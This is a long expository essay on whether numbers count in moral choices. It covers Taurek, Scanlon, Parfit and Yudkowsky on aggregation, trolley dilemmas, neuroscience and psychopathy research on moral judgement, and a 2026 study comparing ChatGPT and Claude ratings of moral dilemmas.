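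Many people would rather spare one person a day of agony than spare any number of people a day of minor pain. They seem to share Taurek's refusal to add. Parfit's alternative explanation is that they want to help whoever would be worst off, and he tests the two explanations with an example. Yesterday many people were in agony, while one man, Z, had a minor pain. Today a doctor can spare Z a day of agony or spare each of the others a day of minor pain. If she helps the others, Z will have had a day of agony and a day of minor pain. If she helps Z, each of the others will have had both. Z is therefore not the worst off, and anyone who now feels less sure about helping him was probably moved by concern for the worst off. Parfit allows that someone might still put Z first, on the view that the most urgent claim doesn't always lie on the side of the worst outcome. That person could still choose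 to save a million people from a harm rather than one person from the same harm.

Parfit thought there was some reason to toss a coin, but not enough. In his view, David's bad luck is that his claim is outweighed, and a coin toss can only pass bad luck on to others. He thought equal concern supported the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

### The separateness of persons

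In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls charged that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. A woman may sensibly accept an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache, because she herself benefits. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, where one person may bear the pain so that someone else is spared the toothache, and the first person is not compensated. Parfit's step from fifty headaches in one life to fifty headaches in fifty lives is the kind Rawls objected to.

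It doesn't follow that numbers are irrelevant. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) points out that Taurek is insensitive in a way comparable to the utilitarian. Even if five deaths are not a greater loss to anyone than one, four more people suffer a loss, and it's hard to see why their losses should count for nothing.

T. M. Scanlon built a theory on the separateness of persons in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He held that a moral principle must be justifiable to each individual separately, so nobody can object to it on behalf of a crowd. In his best-known example, the Transmitter Room, electrical equipment has fallen on a man's arm at a television station during a World Cup match. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by stopping the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and his injury will not get worse if they wait an hour until the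 match is over. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

Suppose Jones's hour of shocks counts as a million units of harm and missing fifteen minutes of football counts as one. If two million people are watching, adding gives two million units against one million, and Jones has to wait. Scanlon compares Jones with each viewer in turn instead of adding, and Jones's harm is a million times greater every time. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) posted Scanlon's passage during that year's tournament and doubted, perhaps not quite seriously, that most people agree with it.

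### Breaking the tie

Comparing people one at a time leaves Scanlon with a problem, because David's claim is as strong as the claim of any one of the five. He and the philosopher Frances Kamm both wanted to save the larger group without adding claims together. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, explains their argument with three people. If a rescuer can save only Alan or only Bob, she may save either. Suppose Christine is with Bob, so that the rescuer can save both of them or Alan alone. If the rescuer may still save either side, Christine can complain that her life made no difference. Bob's claim balances Alan's, so Christine's must break the tie in favor of saving her and Bob.

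Michael Otsuka objected that Christine's claim against Alan alone would only produce another tie. It breaks the tie only in combination with Bob's claim, so the rescuer is still weighing the combined claims of a group. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, agrees with Otsuka about this case, and also reports Rahul Kumar's reply that the person in the fuller boat is lucky in his company and makes no joint claim. That reply seems inadequate, since his luck helps him only if the rescuer has a reason to go where there are more people.

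Doggett has a different objection. He thinks Christine makes a difference even on Taurek's view, because the rescuer may now save her, and must do so if they save Bob. Her presence doesn't determine whom the rescuer must save, but anyone who insists that it should is assuming that numbers count.

In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka argues that people who refuse to add up harms to different people can end up unable to choose at all, though he did not intend this objection to help Taurek. In his example, four people are paralysed in all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. One pill restores both arms to any of the first three patients, and further pills do them no good. The fourth patient regains one limb for each pill.

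| Who gets the pills | Limbs restored among the first three | Limbs restored to the fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one to each of the first three | 2, 2 and 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B: two of the three, and one to the fourth | 2, 2 and 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C: one of the three, and two to the fourth | 2, 0 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| D: all to the fourth | 0, 0 and 0 | 3 | 3 |

A doctor who compares patients in pairs prefers A to B, because the pill that goes to a different patient would save two limbs for one of the three but only one limb for the fourth. For the same reason, she prefers B to C and C to D. But when she compares D directly with A, the fourth patient stands to gain three limbs and nobody else more than two, so she prefers D, and her preferences form a cycle. Otsuka says that Scanlon faces the same difficulty if he always favours the larger individual loss. A doctor who adds up the limbs avoids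 the cycle and picks A, because it saves the most.

In *Aggregation and two moral methods*, Kamm (2005) replied to Otsuka by distinguishing several ways of comparing people in pairs. Philosophers still disagree about whether any version avoids the circle.

### A trapped miner and 100,000 small risks

Taurek's six people all face certain death, but the benefits of public spending are usually less definite. In his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, Schelling illustrated statistical lives with a decline in hospital facilities that slightly raises the number of preventable deaths.

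Suppose a town council can afford only one of two projects. It can dig out a trapped miner who will otherwise certainly die, or clear the water supply of a contaminant that gives each of 100,000 residents a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Cleaning the water saves ten lives on average, since 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10.

| Standard | For the miner | For clean water | What the council should do |
|---|---|---|---|
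| Total expected deaths prevented | 1 | 10 | Clean the water |
| Strongest individual claim, judged before the outcome | 1 | 0.0001 | Rescue the miner |
| Strongest individual claim, judged after the outcome | 1 | 1 | A tie, unless numbers break it |

In the second row, the strength of a claim is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so the miner's claim is 10,000 times as strong as any resident's. Adding residents doesn't change this, so the miner would still have the strongest claim even if the water supplied 100 million people and was expected to kill 10,000 of them.

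Once the outcome is known, the probabilities no longer apply. If the residents' risks are independent, the chance that the water kills nobody is about 1 in 22,000, so the council can be practically certain that it will kill someone. That person will lose as much as the miner would. The strongest claims on each side are then equal, and the council faces the same kind of choice as in the case of David and the five. Taurek would toss a coin, while Kamm and Scanlon would let the other nine deaths break the tie.

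In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging people's claims before the outcome is known. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. A second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of no protection. Judging afterwards favours the first vaccine, because a dead child's complaint is far stronger than a limping child's. Yet a parent thinking only of her own child might reasonably choose the second. Judging afterwards raises the same problem for almost any useful public project. Scanlon himself thought that a society may build television transmitters even if it is nearly certain that some worker will be hurt as badly as Jones.

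Judging beforehand is a problem because the verdict can depend on who knows what. Suppose a laboratory has a sealed envelope with the names of the ten people the water will kill. While it stays sealed, the council has to rescue the miner. Once someone opens it, ten residents have claims as strong as his, though no one's fate has changed. A defender of Frick's view can say that justification always depends on what people know when they act, but then a council that wanted to save the miner would have a strange reason to keep the envelope sealed.

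The verdict also depends on whether people choose before they know who will be in danger. Suppose all 100,001 people had to choose a policy before anyone knew who would be in the mine, and each was equally likely to be the miner. Rescuing the miner would give each person about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, while cleaning the water would give each a 1 in 100,001 chance. Everyone would choose clean water to lower their own risk, and no one would have to believe that ten deaths are worse than one.

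Taurek accepts agreements of this kind, and uses one to explain why a coast guard captain may have a duty to sail first to the larger of two groups stranded on a volcanic island. The islanders could have agreed on that policy in advance because it gives each of them the best chance of being rescued. But he adds that the bargain would not be equal if a few of them always lived at the far end of the island and knew it. Miners are in that position because they face a risk of being trapped underground that accountants don't.

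Frick treats being able to justify an action to each person as one part of morality, so a large enough difference in total welfare can outweigh even the strongest individual claim. He also contributed to *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, a collection about whether the preference for known victims can be justified. The argument for the miner would justify only some of that preference, because it depends on how much risk falls on one person. It doesn't justify donors' giving more because they have seen a child's photograph.

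In the same book, Caspar Hare describes a complication in judging claims afterwards. Suppose that cleaning the water cuts each resident's risk of death from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, so that about thirty people die if the council leaves the water alone and about twenty if it acts. Once thirty people have died, there may be no fact about which ten would have lived. If each of the thirty lost a one in three chance of survival, the strongest claim on their side is only a third of the miner's, and the council should have rescued him after all, even though cleaning the water would have saved ten lives on average.

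Schelling asked what people at risk would pay to reduce that risk. If each resident would give $100 for clean water, the town could raise $10 million. Asking this is a good way to find out whether residents think the project is worth its cost, but it can't show that they have a better claim than the miner to money already in the council's account.

### The case for multiplying

Defenders of aggregation can accept that persons are separate. They add up harms because each person matters, and they think that someone who ignores the fifth death has failed to take the fifth person seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, makes their case most combatively in *Circular Altruism* (2008). He offers a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90 per cent chance of saving 500, with nobody saved otherwise. He says most people take the 400, although the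 gamble saves 450 on average. When he describes the same options as 100 certain deaths or a 10 per cent chance of 500 deaths, he says most people prefer the gamble. Yudkowsky thinks that a person's discomfort with a gamble weighs very little against fifty lives, and he advises people to "shut up and multiply".

This example is a good argument for multiplying by probabilities, but it doesn't require anyone to add up different people's losses. If all 500 people have the same chance of being among the 400, the certain option gives each of them an 80 per cent chance of survival and the gamble gives each 90 per cent, so everyone should want the gamble. If the council already knows which 100 people the certain option would leave to die, those 100 gain 90 percentage points from the gamble and the others lose 10, so the strongest individual claims still favour it and Scanlon could agree with Yudkowsky.

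Their real disagreement is about many small harms. Yudkowsky had earlier asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. He thinks the specks are worse. He argues in small steps, each making the suffering slightly milder and the number of people vastly greater. Someone who accepts every step but rejects the conclusion has circular preferences, which gives the essay its title.

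Otsuka gives a version with 26 buttons. The first spares one person an afternoon of excruciating pain. Each later button spares twice as many people a slightly milder pain, until the last spares nearly 34 million people an afternoon of the mildest pain. Most people would prefer each button to the one before it, but would also prefer the first to the last. Otsuka suggests that they may be neglecting small differences in pain, so that at some step sparing twice as many people doesn't outweigh the pain being milder. He leaves open whether the problem is more fundamental. Yudkowsky accepts every step and would press the last button.

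His position has the advantage that measuring harms on a fixed scale, weighting them by probability and adding them up puts all the options in one order without circles. A program that followed it would never be stuck choosing between pills or buttons. But it would leave Jones under the equipment if enough people were watching the broadcast, and people who find that monstrous have a reason to doubt that harms should be added this way.

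### Impartial ways not to add

Parfit thought that equal concern leads to counting, and if he were right, an impartial machine would have to add up harms to different people. Muñoz compares rescues with elections to argue that he was wrong. Majority rule treats voters equally because swapping two voters' preferences never changes the result. Unanimity rule, which gives every voter a veto, passes the same test, but it lacks responsiveness, meaning that one more vote breaks a tie. Parfit's view works like majority rule and Taurek's like unanimity rule, so both count each person for one. They differ only about whether an additional person must break a tie.

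Muñoz suspects that no argument from neutral premises can settle whether numbers count, though he allows that one of Hare's arguments might succeed. He himself finds Taurek's view almost incredible. If he is right about impartiality, a program that tossed a coin between David and the five would be as impartial as one that saved the five. A programmer who builds Gips's sum into a machine takes a side in this dispute, and calculating the sum more accurately wouldn't show that the side was right.

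The choice matters less in David's case than the coin toss suggests, because few critics of summing agree with Taurek entirely. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, holds that numbers matter but that people need not always save the greater number. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, looks for a justification of adding that starts from individuals. Others defend limited aggregation, which allows many serious harms to outweigh a worse one but ignores trivial harms. On that view, some number of lost legs outweighs a death, but no number of itchy noses does. Most of these critics would let a program that sums harms decide how to divide the drug, but not what to do in the transmitter room case.

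## The footbridge dilemma and the part emotion plays in moral judgement

In Taurek's example, the owner of the drug decides whom to help, but he doesn't kill anyone. The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson described cases in which saving five people means killing one. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save them is to push a very large stranger off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people would turn the trolley, but most would refuse to push the stranger.

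Impartial calculation gives the same answer in both cases, since each act kills one person and saves five. If the usual answers are correct, a machine that only compares totals will judge the footbridge case wrongly. If they are not, most people judge that case wrongly, and a machine without their reaction to pushing might do better.

Some defend the usual answers with Kant's idea that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Pushing the stranger uses his body to stop the trolley, while the man on the side track just happens to be there. But suppose the side track loops back to the main line, so that the trolley would still kill the five if it did not hit the man first. Turning the trolley onto this track also uses the man's body, yet most people still approve. The philosopher Selim Berker writes in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that nearly every principle proposed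 so far has met a counterexample of this kind.

### Greene's brain scans

Joshua Greene, who trained as a philosopher before turning to psychology, asked what causes the two answers instead of looking for a principle that would justify them. Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, put 60 dilemmas to nine people in each of two experiments. The participants answered inside a scanner that tracks brain activity by measuring oxygen in the blood. Greene and colleagues called a moral dilemma personal if the proposed act would probably cause serious bodily harm to particular people by some means other than deflecting an existing threat. By this test, pushing the stranger is personal and turning the trolley is impersonal.

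Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and generally less in areas linked to working memory. In the second experiment, people also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject one, as if they had to overcome a reaction against it. Greene and colleagues called their conclusion descriptive and did not claim to have shown that any act was right or wrong.

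Greene developed these results into the dual-process theory of moral judgement, according to which deontological judgements come mainly from quick emotional reactions and utilitarian judgements mainly from slower reasoning about harms and benefits. In the footbridge case, the emotional reaction against pushing someone is usually strong enough to override this reasoning. The reaction is weaker in the switch case, so people decide by comparing one death with five. Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, reported further scans consistent with competition between the two processes.

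Berker found several faults in the evidence. People took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of a personal harm and 5.0 to reject one, but the dilemmas included cases such as pushing a hated boss off a building, which nearly everyone quickly rejected. When Greene and colleagues later left such cases out, they found no reliable difference in time. One brain area associated with emotion was also more active when people gave utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas.

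The way Greene sorted the dilemmas was another problem. In one of Frances Kamm's examples, a trolley is heading towards five people on a giant turntable. Someone can save them by spinning the turntable, but it will ram into a bystander and kill him. This harm is personal by Greene's test, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. Greene has since agreed that the test does not work. Kahane and Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the original dilemmas. Greene had used 19 personal dilemmas in both experiments, and a majority of the philosophers saw a choice between a utilitarian option and a deontological one in only five of them. Berker still thinks that some version of the dual-process theory may well be true.

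### Patients who accepted more sacrifices

Brain scans can't easily show whether an emotion causes a moral judgement or follows from it. Patients who have lost some of their emotional responses provide a better test. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six people with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain that helps to produce emotions such as compassion and guilt. The patients had largely normal intelligence and still knew the usual social and moral norms. But their bodies reacted weakly to disturbing pictures, and most showed severely reduced empathy and guilt in daily life. The study compared them with twelve patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people.

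All three groups gave similar answers to non-moral questions and to impersonal dilemmas. They also agreed about eight of the 21 personal dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and the patients rejected all eight acts. In the other 13, a harm would bring a large benefit, such as smothering a baby to save several people. The patients were more likely than the other groups to accept the harm in each of these, and their odds of accepting it were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If the healthy group accepted the harm in 30 per cent of their answers, the patients would accept it in about 67 per cent of theirs.

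Koenigs and colleagues suggest that patients who felt no strong aversion to the harm relied instead on rules they knew, including one to do the most good. Caltech's press release about the study, *Certain Types of Brain Damage Can Improve Utilitarian Moral Judgments, Research Shows*, described the patients as able to quickly "do the arithmetic". The word "improve" in the title implies that the utilitarian answers are better, which the experiment could not have shown.

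Findings from other groups are consistent with the idea that emotion restrains people from accepting sacrifices. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin reacts more strongly to such dilemmas are less willing to endorse the harm. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, an area important for memory, had more emotional arousal and gave fewer utilitarian answers. In *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012) found that 20 people dependent on alcohol gave more utilitarian answers than 20 healthy people, though it would be odd to infer from this that alcohol dependence improves moral reasoning.

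The patients studied by Koenigs and colleagues were adults when their brains were damaged, which may explain why they still rejected the plainly selfish harms. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a review of the field, reports that damage to the same area before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour. Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) found that people with such early damage were more willing to endorse harming others for their own benefit. People may therefore need emotion to learn moral norms, even if they can later apply many of them without it.

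### The same kind of patient and ten dollars

If losing emotion made people rely on calculation, these patients should also calculate well about money. Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Accepting an offer of $2 leaves both players with more money than rejecting it, so a calculation that counts only money favours accepting, whether it is selfish or impartial. The patients responded to offers from 22 proposers and rejected splits of $7 to $3, $8 to $2 and $9 to $1 more often than the comparison groups did.

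The footbridge results would lead one to expect roughly the opposite. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that altered emotion offers no simple explanation of both results, and adds that the game involved real money while the dilemmas were imaginary. Koenigs and colleagues think the damage weakened the patients' concern for other people, which matters in the dilemmas, and separately made it hard for them to control their anger when someone treated them unfairly.

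Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino, in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, proposed instead that the patients put too little value on money they could not see. In their version of the game, seven patients rejected unusually many unfair offers when they saw on a screen what they would receive later. When the proposer handed over an envelope of cash, the patients accepted about as often as other people. If they are right, the patients had trouble weighing abstract future benefits, which a good calculator has to do.

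Similar patients also do badly at other parts of moral reasoning. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that they tend to ignore intentions and judge acts by their outcomes, including when someone tries to harm another person and fails. Someone calculating impartially would not judge this way, because putting poison in someone's coffee has a terrible expected result even if the victim doesn't drink it.

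Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, asked these patients to choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. Their choices varied more from one occasion to the next than healthy people's did, but they did not go in a circle as those of Otsuka's doctor did. Berker adds that many people with this kind of damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives. Anyone who uses their moral verdicts as a model for the rest of us has to explain why their way of reasoning works well in trolley cases when it works so badly in their own lives.

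### Accepting a sacrifice and caring about everyone

Someone might accept the stranger's death because she cares equally about all six people, or because she doesn't much mind pushing someone off a bridge. Her answer to the footbridge question doesn't show which reason she has. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro (2011) gave about two hundred students a set of sacrificial dilemmas and several personality questionnaires. Students who accepted more sacrifices scored higher on average for psychopathic traits, for Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others) and for the feeling that life is meaningless, though few would have been diagnosed as psychopaths. Bartels and Pizarro objected to treating utilitarian answers as the correct ones when measuring how well people reason, because by that measure some of the best moral reasoners would be people with strikingly antisocial traits. They did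 not conclude that utilitarianism is false.

The philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues (2015) then asked whether people who accept sacrificing one person to save several also share the utilitarian's demanding concern for strangers, which Gips illustrated with the cinema ticket. In four studies, they found little sign of this. People who accepted more of these sacrifices were more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business, more sympathetic to egoism and less inclined to identify with humanity as a whole, and they gave less to charity when they had the chance. Their answers to the dilemmas did not predict whether they thought people should make personal sacrifices or help distant strangers.

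In 2018 Kahane and another group of colleagues proposed that ordinary utilitarian thinking has two dimensions. One is instrumental harm, a willingness to harm some people to help a greater number. The other is impartial beneficence, a concern for everyone's welfare that gives no special weight to oneself or one's family. They measured each by asking people how much they agreed with a few general statements. A person high in impartial beneficence might agree that she ought to give up a leg if that were the only way to save a stranger's life. In the general public the two dimensions were only weakly related. Psychopathic traits were associated with instrumental harm, and empathic concern with impartial beneficence.

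A consistent utilitarian needs both a willingness to harm one person to save more and an impartial concern for everyone, and philosophers who hold the theory usually score high on both. But the footbridge dilemma tests only the willingness to harm. Pushing the stranger doesn't show that a person or machine is impartial, since all six people are strangers and the one deciding gives up nothing. In these data, people with more concern for strangers also felt more for others, which counts against the idea that impartial people are unemotional.

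These correlations don't show any one person's reasons. A doctor in a war, for example, may accept terrible sacrifices out of care for her patients. The correlations also don't show whether the act is right, because a bad person can give a correct answer. Greene could reply that the students with psychopathic traits lacked the emotional alarm that misleads everyone else, and that they only need some concern for other people.

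Researchers disagree about how much of morality psychopaths grasp. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether they could distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Small children say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals and found that the psychopaths did not make the distinction. To his surprise, they treated conventional rules as if they were moral ones, perhaps because they wanted to look reformed.

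Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) removed that incentive by telling more than a hundred prisoners in advance how many of the listed acts were wrong only by convention. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores then did about as well as those with lower scores, although some emotional and antisocial traits were still associated with worse performance. Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) found that psychopathic offenders answered moral dilemmas much as other people do, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. If so, psychopaths mainly lack the fourth ability, acting for the right reasons. If Blair was closer to the truth, a lack of feeling also stops people from seeing why some acts are wrong.

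### The debunking argument and Berker's reply

A debunking argument says that a moral intuition deserves no trust because of what causes it. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), and Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), used such an argument against the intuition that pushing the stranger is wrong. Singer's explanation of the intuition is evolutionary. For most of human history, people could harm one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we inherited a strong reaction against violence of that kind. Nobody inherited a reaction to railway switches. The argument can be set out like this:

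1. People judge that pushing is wrong and turning the trolley is not because the thought of pushing causes an emotional reaction.
2. The reaction responds to how close and physical the harm is.
3. How close and physical a harm is makes no moral difference.
4. The reaction therefore responds to something morally irrelevant, and the judgement it causes deserves no trust.
5. The judgement that five deaths are worse than one does not depend on a reaction of this kind.
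6. When the two judgements conflict, people should therefore follow the second.

Singer and Greene think this gives a reason to distrust deontological intuitions in general. (Greene extends it to the feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, which comes up in the next section.)

Berker first dismisses two shorter arguments that readers may take from Singer and Greene. The first is that deontological intuitions are unreliable just because they are emotional. This does not answer the many philosophers who think that emotions help people to see what matters. The second is that emotional processes are crude shortcuts in other areas of thought and so must be crude shortcuts in ethics. Psychologists can show that a shortcut misleads people about probability because they can work out the correct probability, but nobody can check an intuition about the footbridge case in this way without first assuming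 an answer.

The longer argument avoids both mistakes, but Berker says that it depends on premise 3, the claim that closeness makes no moral difference. That claim is itself a moral judgement, which people reach by thinking about cases and which no brain scan could establish. Anyone who accepts it already has a reason to doubt the intuition about pushing, whichever part of the brain the intuition comes from. Berker concludes that attempts to draw moral lessons from these scans either make a bad inference or rest on a moral premise that makes the scans unnecessary.

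Berker's point about the scans seems right, judging by what they contributed, but experiments on behaviour can still support premise 2. Greene and colleagues found in 2009 that about three in ten people approved of pushing the stranger by hand, while about six in ten approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a remote switch. In both versions someone uses the stranger's body to stop the trolley. Few deontologists would say that the trapdoor makes the killing much better, and they might not have guessed that it affects people's verdicts so strongly. Greene defended the value of such findings in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), while accepting that a moral conclusion also needs a moral premise. The philosopher Peter Königs (2018) restates Berker's objection and notes that Greene's argument has since changed several times.

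Even with a good premise 2, the argument proves less than Singer wants. Four in ten people still reject using the trapdoor, so physical force can't explain the whole intuition. The judgement about numbers also needs its own support, since Taurek and Scanlon would deny that five deaths outweigh one simply by adding up. And someone who decides that the switch and footbridge cases are morally alike can remove the inconsistency either by approving of pushing or by disapproving of turning the trolley. Thomson chose something like the second option in 2008, when she concluded that a bystander may not turn the trolley onto the one person, though the trolley's driver may. A machine that treated the two cases alike could consistently give either verdict.

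### Hume, Kant and their successors

David Hume thought that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, and that moral distinctions come from feeling. Berker points out that this is a problem for anyone who assigns emotion to only one side of the dual-process theory. On Hume's view, the person who compares five deaths with one also relies on a feeling, because the numbers give her no reason to act unless she minds that people die. Hume knew that we feel more for people close to us. His remedy was to learn to judge from a common point of view that corrects for distance, much as we learn that a faraway house is not really small.

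In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt drew on experiments to defend a version of Hume's view. He argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people then look for reasons to support them, as a lawyer does for a client. His best-known evidence is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception, and are glad that they did. Many people call this wrong, give reasons that the story rules out, and still call it wrong when they run out of reasons. But Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many participants did not believe the story's claim that no harm would follow, and any who expected harm did have a reason for their judgement.

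Evidence from experiments that change people's mood is also mixed. Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006) found that people were more willing to push the stranger after watching a funny television clip. Others reported that disgust makes moral judgements harsher, even when it has nothing to do with the act. When Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined the disgust experiments, they found an effect of about d = 0.11, roughly as small as the average identifiable victim effect, and it disappeared after a correction for publication bias. In *Our multi-system moral psychology* (2010), Cushman, Young and Greene think there is strong evidence that emotional intuition drives many moral judgements, but they don't think it fully explains moral judgement.

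Kant held that reason supplies both the moral law and a motive to follow it. He imagined a man whose own sorrows have ended his sympathy for others, but who still helps them because it is his duty. Kant thought the man's help had real moral worth only then. In the twentieth century, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described moral development as progress in reasoning. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett (2002) defends a Kantian view with the example of autistic people who find it hard to read what others feel, but who care a great deal about treating them rightly and work out how to do so. In her view, the main thing psychopaths lack is this concern to act on reasons, not empathy. Joshua May, in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), argues that emotions mostly affect moral judgement by drawing attention to facts that people then reason about.

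These views imply different possible advantages for an unemotional machine. If Kennett and May are right, a machine could in principle reason well about morality without feeling anything, as long as it had some other way to detect that an act humiliates or frightens someone. If Hume is right, it could work out the consequences of an act very accurately but would have to rely on someone else's concerns to determine which consequences matter. A language model has many such concerns to imitate, because the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers had feelings about acts such as pushing a stranger off a bridge.

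### Two language models and twelve dilemmas

Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, tested the common assumption that machines give utilitarian answers to such dilemmas. They gave OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.0 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, apparently version 3.5, twelve dilemmas that 1,675 bilingual Iranians had answered in earlier studies. When a model replied that it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to choose one of the options.

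Both models answered no when asked only whether they would push the stranger, while 36 per cent of the people who answered in Persian or English said they would push him. In a version that also offered a switch, both models chose the switch, while 27 per cent of people chose to push, 34 per cent chose the switch and 39 per cent chose to do nothing. When a hospital director could save five patients by taking his own son off a ventilator, both models answered that he should, as did just over half the people.

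In six other dilemmas, the models rated each option from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). Three show the pattern well. In the first, a hospital director can give a young man's ventilator to five other patients, or leave him on it and connect them too, which lowers his oxygen until he dies. In the second, doctors can save five people by using the organs of a patient who will never wake from a coma, or by giving them the intensive care that an elderly woman needs to survive. In the third, a company can save its staff from rebels by shooting one employee, or by handing him over to smugglers, in whose custody he will die.

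| Dilemma | More direct harm (ChatGPT, Claude) | Less direct harm (ChatGPT, Claude) | Doing nothing (ChatGPT, Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 2, 4 | 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Intensive care | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Company | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |

A consistent utilitarian would rate the two harms in the ventilator case equally, because the young man dies and the five live either way. Both models rated the less direct harm as better. In the intensive care case, a utilitarian would probably choose to use the organs, since a patient who will never wake has less to lose than the elderly woman, but the models rated the other option as much better. Claude also rated doing nothing as better than sacrificing one employee in the company case. Still, the models accepted some harm and usually rated doing nothing lowest. Their answers look more like a common human compromise, in which saving more people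 counts for a lot but how they are saved also matters.

Barabadi and colleagues call this sensitivity to context. The evidence for it is weak because their tables show only one answer from each model to each question, so a figure of 100% means the model gave that answer once. They used the public websites at the default settings and did not control the temperature. In Raiyan's donation experiments, changing the temperature was enough to reverse a model's preference. Some apparent differences between dilemmas may therefore be due to chance. The human participants were all Iranian and mostly Muslim, so their answers are a narrow standard for what humans would say.

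The classification is doubtful for three of the twelve dilemmas. Barabadi and colleagues count it as utilitarian to keep money from a lost wallet, lie on a résumé or have lunch with a judge to win a case. Both models refused to do any of these. But the person who keeps the money benefits at someone else's expense, like Gips's egoist, and an impartial calculation might well favour returning it. We therefore can't tell from a model's refusal to keep the money whether the model is a utilitarian.

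Barabadi and colleagues also report a further comparison, in which ChatGPT's choices stayed the same 82.4 per cent of the time and Claude's 70.6 per cent. According to the table's caption, these figures compare the original models with ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but according to the text, they show what happened when the options appeared in a different order. Some verdicts therefore changed either when the companies updated their models or in response to the order of the options, which is morally irrelevant.

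## Punishment: retributive intuitions in people, judges and language models

Baron and Ritov (1993), in *Intuitions about Penalties and Compensation in the Context of Tort Law*, asked students, retired judges, economists and others what a company should pay when its product injures someone. In one case, a child dies from a side effect of a flu vaccine. In another, a woman becomes sterile after taking a birth control pill. The cases came in two versions: a heavy fine would lead the company either to make a safer product or to stop making the product, although no competitor sold anything as safe. Most participants thought the penalty should be the same in both versions.

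An impartial calculation would give different results for the versions. Suppose the vaccine saves 200 children a year and kills one. A fine that leads to a harmless vaccine saves one more child a year. A fine that ends production saves that child but lets 200 others die, a net loss of 199. Participants who kept the fine anyway seem to have followed a retributive intuition, the sense that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer in proportion to the wrong, whatever the consequences.

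Desert doesn't explain all of their answers. In some scenarios the government compensated the victim and collected the penalty, so participants could set the two amounts separately. They chose larger penalties when the money went straight to the victim than when it went to the government, although the company's conduct was the same. They also varied the compensation according to whether people or nature had caused the injury, and whether it came from an act or a failure to act, although the victim's needs were the same in each case.

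### Desert and deterrence

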